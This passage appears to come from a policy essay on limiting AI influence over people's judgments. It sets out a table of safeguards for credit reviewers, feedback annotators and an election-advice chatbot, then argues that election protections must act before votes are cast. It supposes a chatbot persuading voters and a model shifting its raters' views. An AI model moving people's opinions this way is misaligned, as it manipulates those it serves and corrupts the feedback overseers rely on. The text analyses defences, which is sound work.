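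| Limit influence | The lender changes how it displays scores if reviewers drift too far from the panel | The objective penalises predicted changes in users' views | The adviser may move opinion no further than an official leaflet does |
| Govern how values form | Reviewers must give a reason from the file when they relabel someone | Annotators read the best opposing answer and judge again a week later | The adviser presents each side's best case and shows people how to challenge it |
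| Follow role norms | The auditor applies agreed lending standards, whatever the staff have come to prefer | Annotators judge whether an answer meets the standard for a good adviser | The adviser follows rules that all the campaigns accepted beforehand |
| Keep independent sources | Rejected applicants can appeal to someone who uses a different system or none | The developer compares feedback from separate groups with outcomes, where there are any | People can consult advisers from several developers, as well as newspapers and public meetings |

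Votes allow the fewest corrections for AI influence afterwards. An auditor can throw out a label if the reviewer had seen the score, and a developer can give less weight to ratings from people whose views the model has changed. But even if researchers could show that a chatbot had persuaded one voter in five, those votes would still count in full, and a government that discounted them would damage the vote more than the chatbot had. Protections therefore have to work before people vote. Opinions recorded beforehand might justify asking people again, but they can't replace the result.
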